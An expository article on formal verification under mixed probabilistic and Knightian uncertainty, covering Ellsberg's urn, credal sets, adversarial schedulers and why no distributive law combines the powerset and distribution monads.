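# Combining nondeterminism and probability in imprecise world models

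## Two kinds of uncertainty and what it means to compose them

Formal verification means proving, in a mathematical model, that a system meets a stated requirement. When chance plays a part, the requirement is usually a bound on a probability. For example, the probability that a delivery robot gets stuck in the middle of a road might have to be below one in ten thousand per crossing. The model has to include two kinds of uncertainty. If the robot's software flips a fair coin to choose between two routes, the probability of heads is known to be 1/2. But the modeller may have no justified probability for whether a pedestrian will step out in front of the robot, and can only list the possible outcomes.

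A *probabilistic choice*, like the coin flip, has outcomes with known probabilities, while a *nondeterministic choice*, like the pedestrian's, has known options but no probabilities. A guarantee has to hold whatever the pedestrian does, so proving it means assuming the worst case.

Each kind of uncertainty is manageable alone, but problems arise when a model contains both and is made of parts. *Composing* models means building a model of the whole from models of the parts, by running one after another or by putting them side by side. If one engineer proves a bound for a robot's navigation software and another proves a bound for its motors, they can derive a bound for the whole robot from these only if the rules for composing handle both kinds of uncertainty correctly.

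### Ellsberg's urn

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew this distinction between "measurable" uncertainty, which numerical probabilities can represent, and "unmeasurable" uncertainty, which they cannot. The second kind is now called *Knightian* uncertainty. Many economists doubted that the distinction mattered. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage held that a rational person's bets reveal a probability for every event, whether or not any statistics exist, and Kenneth Arrow remarked that Knight's uncertainties looked surprisingly like ordinary probabilities. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, set out these doubts and replied with a class of bets in which many reasonable people do not act on any probabilities, and do not wish to even after thinking it over.

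*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) uses a version of his urn that holds 90 balls. Exactly 30 are red, and each of the others is either green or blue, but nobody knows how many there are of each. When a prize goes to whoever names the colour of the next ball, most people prefer to bet on red. If they had definite probabilities in mind, preferring red to either other colour would mean that P(green) and P(blue) are both below 1/3. But these must add up to 2/3, so no single distribution fits.

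Ellsberg thought that these people lean towards the worst case without expecting it. A verifier has to assume the worst case. Someone who splits the 60 balls evenly gets P(green) = 1/3, which is correct for exactly one of the 61 possible urns. The claim that green comes up at most a third of the time is false for 30 of them. The even split may be a sensible guess, but nobody should base a guarantee on it.

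### Sets of distributions

A probability distribution on a finite set of outcomes is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each outcome, that add up to 1. For the urn it is a triple (P(red), P(green), P(blue)). These triples form a triangle, and each corner gives one colour probability 1. A *mixture* of two distributions p and q is a weighted average r·p + (1 − r)·q, with r between 0 and 1, and lies on the straight line between them. A set of distributions is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members. The *convex hull* of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them, the shape of a rubber band stretched around them together with its interior.

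A *credal set* is a closed convex set of distributions, any of which may be the true description of the world. ("Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so largest and smallest values exist.) For Ellsberg's urn, P(red) is 1/3, P(green) lies anywhere in [0, 2/3], and P(blue) is the remainder. The credal set is the line segment from (1/3, 2/3, 0) to (1/3, 0, 2/3). The even split is its midpoint, but the set does not favor it over any other point. The *upper probability* of green is 2/3 and its *lower probability* is 0. Upper and lower expectations do the same for costs and other quantities.

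60 balls allow only 61 splits, so the urn yields 61 separate points, and the convex hull fills the gaps between them. Filling the gaps doesn't change the worst case, because a bet's expected value under a mixture of two distributions is a weighted average of its expected values under each, and so lies between them. It is therefore enough to check the corners of the set, its *vertices*, and here there are two.

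In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Lynch (2024) considers someone early in 1903 who wonders whether a heavier-than-air machine will fly by the end of the year. The necessary technology may be a century away, in which case the probability is 0, or flight may be feasible but unlikely, in which case the probability is 10%. A credal set can contain both probabilities, but because it is convex, it must then also contain 5%.

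The same device also represents nondeterminism. A *Knightian choice* is a nondeterministic choice read as ignorance of a probability, so the chance of each option may be anything from 0 to 1. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) describes it as a draw from an urn of balls marked "true" and "false", in unknown number and ratio. Each draw comes from a fresh urn, so repeated draws give no information about the odds. A fair coin flip is a draw from an urn with one ball of each kind.

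### One step after another

Liell-Cock and Staton's 2026 paper also gives a small example that helps show how uncertain steps combine. A robot starts on the near side of a road and tries twice to move forward, first to the middle and then to the far side, where it stays. A failed move leaves it where it was.

To run uncertain steps in sequence one needs a rule for feeding the uncertain result of one step into the next. Mathematicians and programmers call such a rule a *monad*. A monad T turns a set X of plain values into a set T(X) of uncertain values, and it comes with two operations. The *unit* η takes a plain value x to the uncertain value η(x) that is certainly x. The *bind*, written >>=, takes an uncertain value t and a next step f, where f assigns an uncertain value f(x) to every x, and returns the overall result t >>= f. Three laws hold:

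- η(x) >>= f equals f(x)
- t >>= η equals t
- (t >>= f) >>= g equals t >>= (x ↦ f(x) >>= g)

The first two laws ensure that adding a step that does nothing leaves a process unchanged. The third, associativity, lets engineers divide a long process into subsystems wherever they like, since the grouping does not affect the result.

The monad for nondeterministic choice is the *powerset monad* P. An uncertain value is a non-empty set of possible values, the unit of x is {x}, and bind applies the next step to every member of the set and takes the union of the results. If each move of the robot may succeed or fail with unknown probability, then the set after one move is {near, middle}. A second move leads from near to {near, middle} and from middle to {middle, far}. The union is {near, middle, far}, so the robot might be in any of the three positions.

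For probabilistic choice it is the *distribution monad* D. An uncertain value is a distribution with finite support, which means that only finitely many values have positive probability. The unit of x gives x probability 1. Bind weights each possible next step by the chance of reaching it:

(p >>= f)(y) = Σₓ p(x) · f(x)(y)

Suppose each move succeeds with probability 0.6. After one move, the robot is on the near side with probability 0.4 and in the middle with probability 0.6. After two moves, it is still on the near side with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. It is in the middle with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and it has crossed with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

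Now let the chance of success be unknown, but somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9 for each move. Liell-Cock and Staton compute the result for the four extreme combinations, two of which give the same distribution:

| Chance that a move succeeds | Far side | Middle | Near side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 both times | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 once and 0.9 once, in either order | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 both times | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

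The three rows are the vertices, and the credal set is the triangle between them. The chance of stopping in the traffic lies between 0.18 and 0.48. Neither P nor D can express this range, because P has no probabilities and D has only one distribution at a time. Simply layering one monad on the other does not work.

### Side by side

Parallel composition combines an uncertain value in X and another in Y into an uncertain pair. For sets, this means forming all the pairs, while for distributions it means multiplying the probabilities, which assumes that the components are independent. If two robots each fail their first move with probability 0.4, the product rule gives a probability of 0.16 that both fail. But if both would slip on the same patch of ice, the true probability may be as high as 0.4.

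A monad gives two ways to pair computations: run the first and then the second, or the second and then the first, returning both results in either case. The monad is *commutative* if the two ways always agree, meaning that two steps that do not use each other's results can go in either order with the same outcome. P and D are both commutative. For probability in general, Liell-Cock and Staton point out that commutativity amounts to Fubini's theorem, which allows one to swap the order of two integrals. Lynch notes that credal sets, by contrast, can be paired in several reasonable ways that give different answers.

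Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels, conditional independence and theorems on sufficient statistics*, develops an abstract setting for all this, following earlier work by Golubtsov and by Cho and Jacobs. A *Markov category* consists of types of value and uncertain processes between them. Processes compose in sequence and side by side, and every type has two special processes, one that copies a value and one that discards it. These must satisfy some natural conditions. For instance, running a process and discarding its output must be the same as never running it. If one flips a fair coin and copies the result, the copies always match, whereas two separate flips match only half the time. A process has no uncertainty exactly when running it once and copying the output is the same as running it twice on copies of the input. In the standard example, the types are finite sets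 and the processes are matrices whose columns are probability distributions, composed in sequence by matrix multiplication. Another example uses functions with several possible values. D and P each give rise to a Markov category. Engineers who draw a system as boxes joined by wires rely on these rules, usually without knowing it, when they assume that sliding one box past another on a separate wire changes nothing.

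### Sound and tight

A composed model is *sound* if its set of behaviours contains every behaviour of the real system. The largest failure probability that the set allows is then an upper bound on the real one. The composition rule must therefore produce a set that contains the true behaviour of the whole whenever the set for each part contains that part's true behaviour.

Mathematics can settle whether a composition rule preserves soundness, but not whether the wheels succeed at least 60% of the time, and it can't correct for something the model leaves out. The table above assumes that the second move's chance of success does not depend on the outcome of the first. Suppose that it does, because the near kerb is dry and the middle of the road is icy. Then the first move may succeed with probability 0.6, and the second with probability 0.9 from the kerb but only 0.6 from the middle. The chance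 of ending in the middle becomes 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. If the requirement is at most 0.5, relying on the bound of 0.48 would mean wrongly accepting this robot.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. The set of all distributions is sound because it contains every behaviour of every system, but the bound it gives on any probability is 1. A bound is *tight* if some behaviour that the assumptions allow reaches it. Under the table's assumptions, 0.48 is tight because the robot reaches it when both moves succeed with probability 0.6.

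Bounds often become loose because a calculation leaves out a connection between quantities. If p and q are the success probabilities of the two moves, the robot stops in the middle with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Each product is at most 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so adding the two maxima gives 0.72. This bound is sound but loose because the first product reaches its maximum only when p is 0.9, and the second only when p is 0.6. An engineer who used it would reject a robot that meets the requirement. The same problem occurs with Ellsberg's urn. Adding the upper probabilities of green and blue gives 4/3, which one would reduce to 1, although the probability of drawing one or the other is exactly 2/3.

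People accept loose bounds because exact ones can take too much computation. With k separate unknowns, there are 2ᵏ extreme combinations to check. Liell-Cock and Staton therefore offer an interval method that needs only one pass and yields bounds they describe as "sound (but not necessarily tight)". Loose bounds lead people to reject good designs, and the looseness tends to grow as parts are added. Unsound bounds are worse, because a proof that relies on them still looks valid.

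### Who needs this

People who verify randomised systems face this problem constantly. A network protocol may flip coins with known odds to avoid collisions, but no one controls the order in which messages arrive. A correct bound therefore has to average over the coin flips and take the worst case over the orderings. In robust statistics, an analyst who doubts the exact form of a model replaces it with a set of nearby models and checks how much the conclusions can change. Liell-Cock and Staton describe similar uses of imprecise probability in economics and engineering, and more recently in machine learning, including reinforcement learning and work on the foundations of safe AI.

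The most explicit request for a way to combine the two kinds of uncertainty comes from Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme at the British research funding agency ARIA that aims at mathematical guarantees for systems that AI builds or controls. In the programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple called for world models that cover probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad", because not every space of possibilities comes with a probability measure. In an appendix, he conceded that the candidate monads were not commutative and asked whether variable names might fix this. Version 2.0 of *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026 by Ammann, the new programme director, still calls for a framework that hosts "both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty" but no longer requires a single monad. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had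 dropped its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the needed skills by default. Ammann reports that the £18m set aside for that work went to the mathematical tools instead. The programme has also stopped counting on a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with applications in cybersecurity.

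## Settling who chooses, when, and with what knowledge

The bound of 0.48 for the robot on the icy road failed because the modeller wrongly assumed that the second move's chance of success did not depend on where the robot stood. Before composing anything, a modeller has to settle what each nondeterministic choice may depend on.

### The matching game

In *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*, Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues (2024) study the probability that a fair coin flip matches the side an adversary names. They write this game as two programs with the same two commands in opposite orders. The adversary may choose in any way, including by flipping its own biased coin.

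Suppose the adversary goes first and names heads with probability q. The chance of a match is

½·q + ½·(1 − q) = ½

whatever q is. Now suppose it goes second and has seen the coin. It can name heads with one probability, a, if the coin shows heads, and with another, b, if the coin shows tails. The chance of a match becomes

½·a + ½·(1 − b)

Copying the coin (a = 1, b = 0) gives 1, naming the opposite side (a = 0, b = 1) gives 0, and other strategies give every value in between. If the coin stands for a secret and the adversary for someone trying to guess it, only the first program has a useful guarantee.

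Finally, suppose the adversary goes second but the coin is hidden under a cup. The adversary can't tell heads from tails, so a and b must be equal, the second formula reduces to the first, and the chance is 1/2 again. Going first hurt the adversary only because it had to choose without knowing the result of the flip, so the order of moves matters only through what the adversary knows.

The exact value of 1/2 also depends on the coin being fair. In *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs* (2020), a "demon" sets one coin, and then a second coin is flipped that lands heads with probability p. The guaranteed chance of a match is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If p is 0.6, a demon trying to prevent a match picks tails, which lowers the chance to 0.4 even though the demon chooses before the second coin lands.

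### Hiding the coin

A *scheduler* is the rule an adversary uses to resolve the nondeterministic choices, given what it can see. Once the scheduler is fixed, only chance remains, so the model has a single distribution over its possible runs. Without a scheduler, there is no single distribution, as *Proving probabilistic correctness statements* explains for a randomised algorithm that gives processes turns at a shared resource.

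An *adaptive* scheduler sees every random outcome so far, while an *oblivious* one sees none. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) represents an oblivious scheduler by a tape of choices written before the program starts. Whoever writes the tape knows the program but not how the coins will land. At each nondeterministic choice, the program reads the next entry on the tape. In this model, the two orders of the matching game mean the same thing.

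Some algorithms work against an oblivious adversary but fail against an adaptive one. One example in the paper is a cache that can hold one of two memory pages. Whenever a request misses, the program fetches the page and picks at random which of the two to keep. An adaptive adversary always requests the page that is not in the cache, so all n requests miss. Against an oblivious adversary, the chance that they all miss is 1/2ⁿ, which for ten requests is less than one in a thousand.

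In another example, Alice and Bob compete to become leader by moving a counter that starts at 0. The scheduler decides who runs in each round. When Alice runs, she raises the counter by one with probability 1/2, and when Bob runs, he lowers it by one with probability 1/2. Alice wins at 2 and Bob wins at −2. A scheduler that sees the counter can keep running whoever is behind, and then nobody ever wins. An oblivious scheduler can favour one candidate, but it can't stop the election from ending, because from any position somebody wins within three rounds with probability at least 1/8.

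Chen and colleagues also prove that every behaviour possible under an oblivious scheduler is possible under an adaptive one. A bound proved for adaptive schedulers therefore remains sound if the real scheduler has less information, although it may be very loose. Assuming that the scheduler has less information than it really does makes a bound unsound.

That mistake is easy to make, because hiding a variable does not always hide its value. Suppose a program flips a coin x, makes a nondeterministic choice y only if x is 0, and then always makes another choice, z. Suppose also that the tape of choices begins 1, 0. If x is 1, the program skips y, and z reads the first entry, which is 1. If x is 0, y reads the first entry and z reads the second, which is 0. So z always equals x even though the chooser never sees x, because the number of earlier choices leaks it. Chen and colleagues handle this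 by marking each source of randomness as private or leaked, and their proof rules treat only the private ones as independent of later choices.

One model may also need choosers with different knowledge. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is placed at random behind one of three doors, the player names a door, and the host opens another door that hides a goat. The player must choose without knowing where the car is, but the host must know so that he never reveals it. Under these assumptions, switching to the remaining door wins with probability 2/3, whichever door the player names and however the host chooses when both other doors hide goats.

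### Sets of distributions and distributions over sets

The order of play also determines how sets and distributions are nested. If the adversary chooses first, it picks a distribution from a set before the outcome is drawn, so the model is a set of distributions. If the random draw comes first, it determines which options the adversary can choose from, so the model is a distribution over sets of options.

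Suppose a firm will send a parcel with one of two couriers, and the modeller does not know which. Courier A is on time with probability 0.9 and courier B with probability 0.6. The modeller can use a set of distributions to find the lowest probability of an on-time delivery, whatever the firm decides, which here is 0.6.

Probabilistic databases are an example of the other arrangement. Suppose a list of suppliers certainly contains firm A, but the entry for firm B comes from a bad scan and is genuine with probability 0.7. The true list is {A, B} with probability 0.7 and {A} with probability 0.3. This model gives the probability that an option is available. It can also give an average cost, once the modeller specifies how the buyer will choose. If A charges £10 and B charges £6, a buyer who sees the true list and takes the cheapest offer pays 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = £7.20 on average.

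Listing the buyer's possible rules turns the supplier model into a set of distributions. A buyer who takes B whenever possible gets B with probability 0.7, and one who always takes A never gets B. The reverse conversion describes a different situation. *Multisets and Distributions* (Kozen and Silva, 2023) turns a list of distributions into a distribution over lists by sampling each one independently. For the couriers, this gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 that both are on time, which is useful if the firm sends a parcel with each but has little relevance if it picks one.

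### Ignorance, freedom and hostility

Modellers use the same notation for a nondeterministic choice no matter who makes it, and even when nobody does. In the *ignorance* reading, which underlies Knightian choices, one precise process is the true one and the modeller doesn't know which. *Hitting Times for Continuous-Time Imprecise-Markov Chains* (2022) adopts this reading for continuous-time random processes and calls it "sensitivity analysis".

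A choice can also be *freedom left to an implementer*. A specification might let a robot pass an obstacle on either side because its writer doesn't care which. A programmer who builds a robot that always passes on the left *refines* the specification, that is, keeps only some of the behaviours it permits. Any bound proved for all the permitted behaviours still holds, since removing members from a set can't raise its maximum.

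In other cases there is a real chooser, or the verifier imagines one to be safe. A *demonic* chooser works against the requirement and an *angelic* one works for it. In the matching game, if the requirement is that the two sides match and the chooser sees the coin, the guaranteed probability of a match is 0 with a demonic chooser and 1 with an angelic one. In *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism*, Ong and Kozen (2026) give control of demonic choices to an outside agent, typically a scheduler, and control of angelic choices to the programmer.

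Many planning models contain both an agent and an adversary, and the outcome depends on what each one knows. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that maximises its reward while an adversary, called "nature", sets the unknown probabilities to minimise it. In one small example, the agent chooses between two actions. If nature sets the probability after seeing the action, the agent can secure a reward of only 30. If nature has to go first, the agent can secure 150 by picking each action half the time.

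Verifiers often assume that an adversary, or "demon", makes the unknown choices, even when they only lack information about how those choices are made. Gürtler and Kaminski (2026), in *noDice*, adapt an example in which a plane is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. At each step the vehicle moves on with probability 0.5 if it is going slowly and 0.75 if it is going fast. The driver isn't trying to cause a crash, but the modeller has no probabilities for the driver's decisions and so looks for the worst pattern of speeds. After three particular sensor readings, the largest probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is about 3.6%. Replacing the unknown decision with a fair coin flip would make the computation easier, but Gürtler and Kaminski warn that the result could be arbitrarily far below the true worst case.

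### When the convex hull is justified

Replacing a set of distributions with its convex hull adds mixtures that may not describe anything real, but there are two good reasons to do it.

One justification for convexity is that the chooser may randomise. An adversary that can flip biased coins can produce every mixture of its options, which is how Zilberstein and colleagues interpret convexity. An implementer can do the same, unless the specification requires a deterministic program.

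The other reason is that only expected values matter. As with Ellsberg's urn, mixtures then leave the worst case unchanged, so an adversary gains nothing by randomising. *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (2020) contains a version of this result for protocols in which several parties generate a random bit together. For any randomised attacker, some deterministic attacker pushes the expected result at least as high, and another pushes it at least as low. This reason applies to the ignorance reading, where there may be no chooser who could randomise.

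Taking the convex hull is harmless only at the point where the modeller takes the expectation. Suppose a box contains either only two-headed coins or only two-tailed ones, and someone takes a coin and flips it twice. The two flips always match. If the modeller takes the hull for a single flip before working out the pair, the set gains a fair coin, whose two flips match only half the time, so the guaranteed probability of a match drops from 1 to 1/2. Taking the hull for the pair of flips does no harm, because every mixture of "two heads" and "two tails" still gives a match. For requirements on quantities other than expected values, such as variance, taking the hull can change the result even for a single flip. The number of heads has variance 0 for either kind of coin in the box, but 1/4 for the fair coin that the hull adds.

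### A checklist for each unknown

Bovy and colleagues describe a delivery drone with three unknown probabilities, which differ in whether and when they change. A dented blade makes the drone drift with a probability that stays the same, while wind pushes it off course with a probability that changes during the flight. A town is also trying out positions for monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones, so the probability of detection can vary until the town chooses the positions and is fixed after that.

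The robot example shows how such differences affect a bound. The robot is now on loose gravel, where a move succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and we again want the largest chance that it is in the middle of the road after two moves.

| What the chance of success may depend on | Largest chance of stopping in the middle |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one value throughout | 0.50 |
| The move: one value for the first, another for the second | 0.62 |
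| The place: one value at the kerb, another in the middle | 0.72 |
| Everything that has happened so far | 0.77 |

The last value comes from a first move that succeeds with probability 0.3 and a second that succeeds with probability 0.8 from the kerb or 0.3 from the middle, which gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.77. The smallest value is easy to get wrong. With a single value p, the chance of stopping in the middle is 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, inside the range. Someone who checks only the ends of the range finds 0.42 and 0.32 and reports a bound that is too low.

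Theories of uncertain processes include these assumptions, often under technical names. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. *Limit Behaviour of Upper and Lower Expected Time Averages* (2020) distinguishes imprecise Markov chains whose unknown probabilities are the same at every step, those whose probabilities may change with time, and those whose probabilities may depend on the whole history. In planning, the assumption that nature chooses separately for every state and action is called *rectangularity*. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), dropping it gives less pessimistic values but makes them harder to compute.

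*Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) proves that fixing the probabilities once gives the same bound as choosing them afresh at every visit, provided that every transition has its own range of probabilities and the question is whether the system *ever* reaches some state. The result doesn't cover the gravel example, which has a deadline of two moves. The two bounds can also differ when the agent can't see the full state. In an example from Bovy and colleagues, such an agent secures 66⅔ against fixed probabilities but only 65½ against changing ones.

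For each unknown in a model, then, the modeller should ask which of these is true, and choose the freer option when in doubt:

- It is fixed once. The same unknown then has to appear everywhere that the model uses it, like the drone's dented blade.
- It is fixed per component. The modeller has to say what counts as a component (a wheel, a place, a time step) and give each its own unknown.
- It is free to react to what has happened. The modeller has to list what it can react to, including anything that leaks through the number or timing of earlier choices.

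## Testing whether the two monads can be layered

Once a modeller has settled what each choice may depend on, they need a rule for running the steps in sequence. When the adversary chooses first, the obvious candidate is PD, in which an uncertain value is any non-empty set of distributions, convex or not. P and D are both monads, but that doesn't guarantee that PD is one, and a three-step program gives reason to doubt it.

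### Flip, forget, choose

The program flips a fair coin, discards the result, and then makes a nondeterministic choice between a and b. Because the result is never used, the program should mean the same as the choice alone.

To work out what it means, one needs a bind for sets of distributions. The natural rule takes a distribution p from the current set S, picks one distribution qₓ from f(x) for every value x that p allows, and averages:

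S >>= f = { Σₓ p(x) · qₓ : p in S, and qₓ in f(x) for each x }

This rule satisfies both unit laws, so only associativity remains to be checked. Suppose we flip a fair coin, forget the result, and then choose nondeterministically between a and b. We also write a and b for the distributions that assign probability 1 to those outcomes. If we group the first two steps, flipping and forgetting leaves a single blank value, and the choice then gives {a, b}. If we group the last two steps instead, forgetting and choosing gives {a, b} for both heads and tails. The rule then picks once for heads and once for tails. Picking a both times gives a, picking b both times gives b, and picking one of each gives ½a + ½b. The second grouping therefore gives {a, b, ½a + ½b} rather than {a, b}, so associativity fails.

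The two groupings disagree, so sequencing is not associative. In the second grouping, the chooser can still react to a coin flip that the program should have discarded, which allows an extra mixture. Like any mixture, it leaves the worst expected cost unchanged, but it changes the answer to other questions, such as whether the outcome is certain once the adversary has fixed its rule. If an engineer split the program between two colleagues, the answer would depend on where the split fell.

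Changing the rule to allow one pick per *set*, rather than one per value, makes the two groupings agree on this program but disagree on another. Here, heads and tails both lead to the set {a, b}, so there is only one pick, and both groupings give {a, b}. But suppose the options carry labels that record the coin. After heads the program chooses between a and b, after tails it chooses between c and d, and a last step erases the labels by turning c into a and d into b. If we group the first two steps, the sets {a, b} and {c, d} are different, so there are two picks and four possible mixtures, which become a, b and ½a + ½b when the labels are erased. If we group the last two steps, both sides of the coin lead to {a, b}, and the single pick gives only a or b.

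Gürtler and Kaminski use another convention in noDice, where a nondeterministic flip may behave like a coin of any bias. Both groupings of the original program then give every mixture of a and b. The groupings agree because the sets are no longer arbitrary. Trying rules one at a time will not show whether some cleverer rule could work for arbitrary sets, because that question covers all possible rules.

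### Beck's conditions

Two steps in PD produce a value in PDPD, a set of distributions over sets of distributions. P can merge two adjacent layers of sets by taking unions, and D can merge two adjacent layers of distributions by averaging, but here the layers alternate. If the middle DP could be turned into PD, the result would be PPDD, which the two monads could then merge into PD.

In 1969 Jon Beck worked out the conditions such a swap must satisfy. A *distributive law* DP ⇒ PD is a map λ, defined for every set X, that turns a distribution over subsets of X into a set of distributions over X and meets the conditions below. In the equations, η is the unit of a monad and μ is its flattening operation, which is union for P and averaging for D.

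| Condition | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Naturality | λ ∘ DP(f) = PD(f) ∘ λ | Renaming values by any function f has the same effect before the swap as after it, even if f gives two values the same name. |
| Unit of D | λ ∘ η_D = P(η_D) | If one set A has probability 1, the result is the set of point distributions on the members of A. |
| Unit of P | λ ∘ D(η_P) = η_P | If every set has a single member, there is nothing to choose, and the result contains exactly one distribution. |
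| Multiplication of D | λ ∘ μ_D = P(μ_D) ∘ λ ∘ D(λ) | With two layers of chance, averaging and then swapping agrees with swapping past each layer and then averaging. |
| Multiplication of P | λ ∘ D(μ_P) = μ_P ∘ P(λ) ∘ λ | With two layers of sets, taking unions and then swapping agrees with swapping past each layer and then taking unions. |

The name "distributive law" comes from arithmetic, where a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c turns a product of sums into a sum of products. The repaired rule above corresponds to the swap that picks one member from each set. This swap meets both unit conditions but fails naturality, because erasing the labels before the swap gives a different result from erasing them after it.

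Beck proved that a distributive law λ makes PD into a monad. The monad's unit sends x to the set whose only member is the distribution that gives x probability 1, and its flattening first applies λ to the middle layers. Zwart and Marsden (2022), in *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws*, point out that the law also comes with standard ways of embedding each monad in the composite, so the combined model can include a component that uses only chance, or only nondeterminism, without changing it.

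Distributive laws correspond one-to-one with *liftings* of one monad to the algebras of the other (Goubault-Larrecq, 2024, *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice*). An algebra of D is a set in which one can take weighted averages, such as costs in pounds. A lifting of P would be a consistent way of averaging *sets* of costs. The obvious method fails. It averages every pair of costs, one from each set, so a half chance of {£0, £10} and a half chance of {£20, £30} give {£10, £15, £20}. But a half chance of {£0, £10} and another half chance of {£0, £10} is just {£0, £10} for certain, while averaging the pairs gives {£0, £5, £10}. The £5 is the same kind of unwanted mixture as in the coin program.

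Papers name these laws differently, so anyone who looks up the results should check the direction of the arrow. Aristote (2025), in *Monotone weak distributive laws over the lifted powerset monad*, calls a law DP ⇒ PD a law "of D over P", while Goubault-Larrecq calls it a law "of P over D". Zwart and Marsden (2018), in *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier version of their paper, complain that the literature is inconsistent and recommend writing out the arrow every time.

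### Plotkin's counterexample

No distributive law DP ⇒ PD exists. Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel published the proof in *Distributing probability over non-determinism* (2006) and credited it to Gordon Plotkin. Their version of the proof uses a monad closely related to D, and Zwart and Marsden restate the proof for D itself.

Suppose a law λ exists, and let Ξ be the distribution that gives the sets {a, b} and {c, d} probability ½ each. Then λ(Ξ) is an unknown set S of distributions on a, b, c and d. The proof uses three renamings of the four values to derive properties of S.

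| Function | a | b | c | d | What Ξ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a | b | a | b | {a, b} with probability 1 |
| f₂ | a | b | b | a | {a, b} with probability 1 |
| f₃ | a | a | c | c | {a} and {c} with probability ½ each |

1. Start with f₁, which is the label-erasing step from the earlier program. It turns {c, d} into {a, b}, so {a, b} now has probability 1. By the unit condition for D, λ must send this to the two point distributions a and b.
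2. By naturality, applying f₁ to the members of S must give the same two point distributions. A member of S that ends up at a can only have used a and c, and one that ends up at b can only have used b and d. So every member of S lies entirely on {a, c} or entirely on {b, d}.
3. Now use f₂, which pairs the values the other way round. It turns {c, d} into {b, a}, which is the same set as {a, b}, so the same reasoning applies. Every member of S lies entirely on {a, d} or entirely on {b, c}.
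4. Each member of S must satisfy both restrictions. But {a, c} and {a, d} share only a, {a, c} and {b, c} share only c, {b, d} and {a, d} share only d, and {b, d} and {b, c} share only b. So every member of S is a point distribution.
5. Finally, f₃ shrinks each set to one member. By the unit condition for P, λ must send the outcome to the set containing only ½a + ½c.
6. By naturality again, S must have a member that f₃ turns into ½a + ½c. That member gives {a, b} probability ½ and {c, d} probability ½, so it is not a point distribution. This contradicts line 4, and λ cannot exist.

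The proof never uses the multiplication conditions, so handling repeated layers differently wouldn't help. The coin doesn't have to be fair, because the same six lines work for any probability r strictly between 0 and 1. It also doesn't matter whether P includes the empty set, as it does in Zwart and Marsden's paper. Moving to continuous spaces doesn't help either, since Goubault-Larrecq reports that the same argument rules out laws between the standard topological versions of the two monads.

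### The opposite order

One could instead try putting probability on the outside. A law PD ⇒ DP would make distributions over sets into a monad, which would suit the supplier example.

One way to turn a set of distributions into a distribution over sets is to sample each distribution once, independently, and collect the results. This is not natural, because renaming outcomes before sampling can give a different result from renaming them afterwards. Take two fair coins, one with sides a and b and the other with sides c and d. Sampling both gives {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d} with probability ¼ each. Renaming c to a and d to b then gives {a} with probability ¼, {b} with probability ¼, and {a, b} with probability ½. But renaming first makes the two coins identical, and because a set does not count duplicates, only one coin is left to sample. The result is then {a} or {b} with probability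 ½ each, and never {a, b}.

No other map works either, as Plotkin's argument shows if we swap the two monads. Suppose a law exists, and let Θ be the distribution over sets that it returns for the set containing ½a + ½b and ½c + ½d. Under both f₁ and f₂, the two distributions become ½a + ½b, so no choice remains and the law must return {a} or {b} with probability ½ each. By the same comparison of pairs as before, every set with positive probability in Θ contains just one value. Under f₃, however, the two distributions become point distributions at a and c, so no chance remains and the law must return {a, c} with probability 1. Every set with positive probability in Θ would then need at least two values, which is a contradiction. Varacca stated in 2003, without proof, that no law PD ⇒ DP exists, and Zwart and Marsden derive this result from a general theorem.

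### Which equations cause the trouble

Zwart and Marsden describe each monad by its operations and the equations they obey. Finite non-empty sets come from an operation x ∨ y, "choose between x and y", which is associative and satisfies x ∨ y = y ∨ x and x ∨ x = x. Distributions come from an operation x +ₚ y for each probability p, meaning "x with probability p and otherwise y". Each satisfies x +ₚ x = x, because a coin flip that leads to the same outcome either way can be ignored. An operation with this property is *idempotent*.

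A 2017 result by Piróg and Staton turns the question about distributive laws into one about rewriting. A law DP ⇒ PD exists exactly when there is a joint theory in which one can rewrite every expression, in essentially one way, so that all the choices are on the outside and all the coins on the inside. Plotkin's Ξ is the expression (a ∨ b) +½ (c ∨ d), and he proved that it has no consistent rewriting of this form.

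The general theorem concerns any two monads S and T on sets, each described by a theory. A *term* is an expression built from a theory's operations and variables. There is no distributive law ST ⇒ TS if the theory of T has a term t(x, y) and the theory of S has a term s(x, y) such that:

- t(x, y) = t(y, x)
- t(x, x) = x
- every T-term equal to t(x, y) contains no variables besides x and y
- s(x, x) = x
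- every S-term equal to a single variable x contains no variable besides x
- every S-term equal to s(x, y) contains at least two variables

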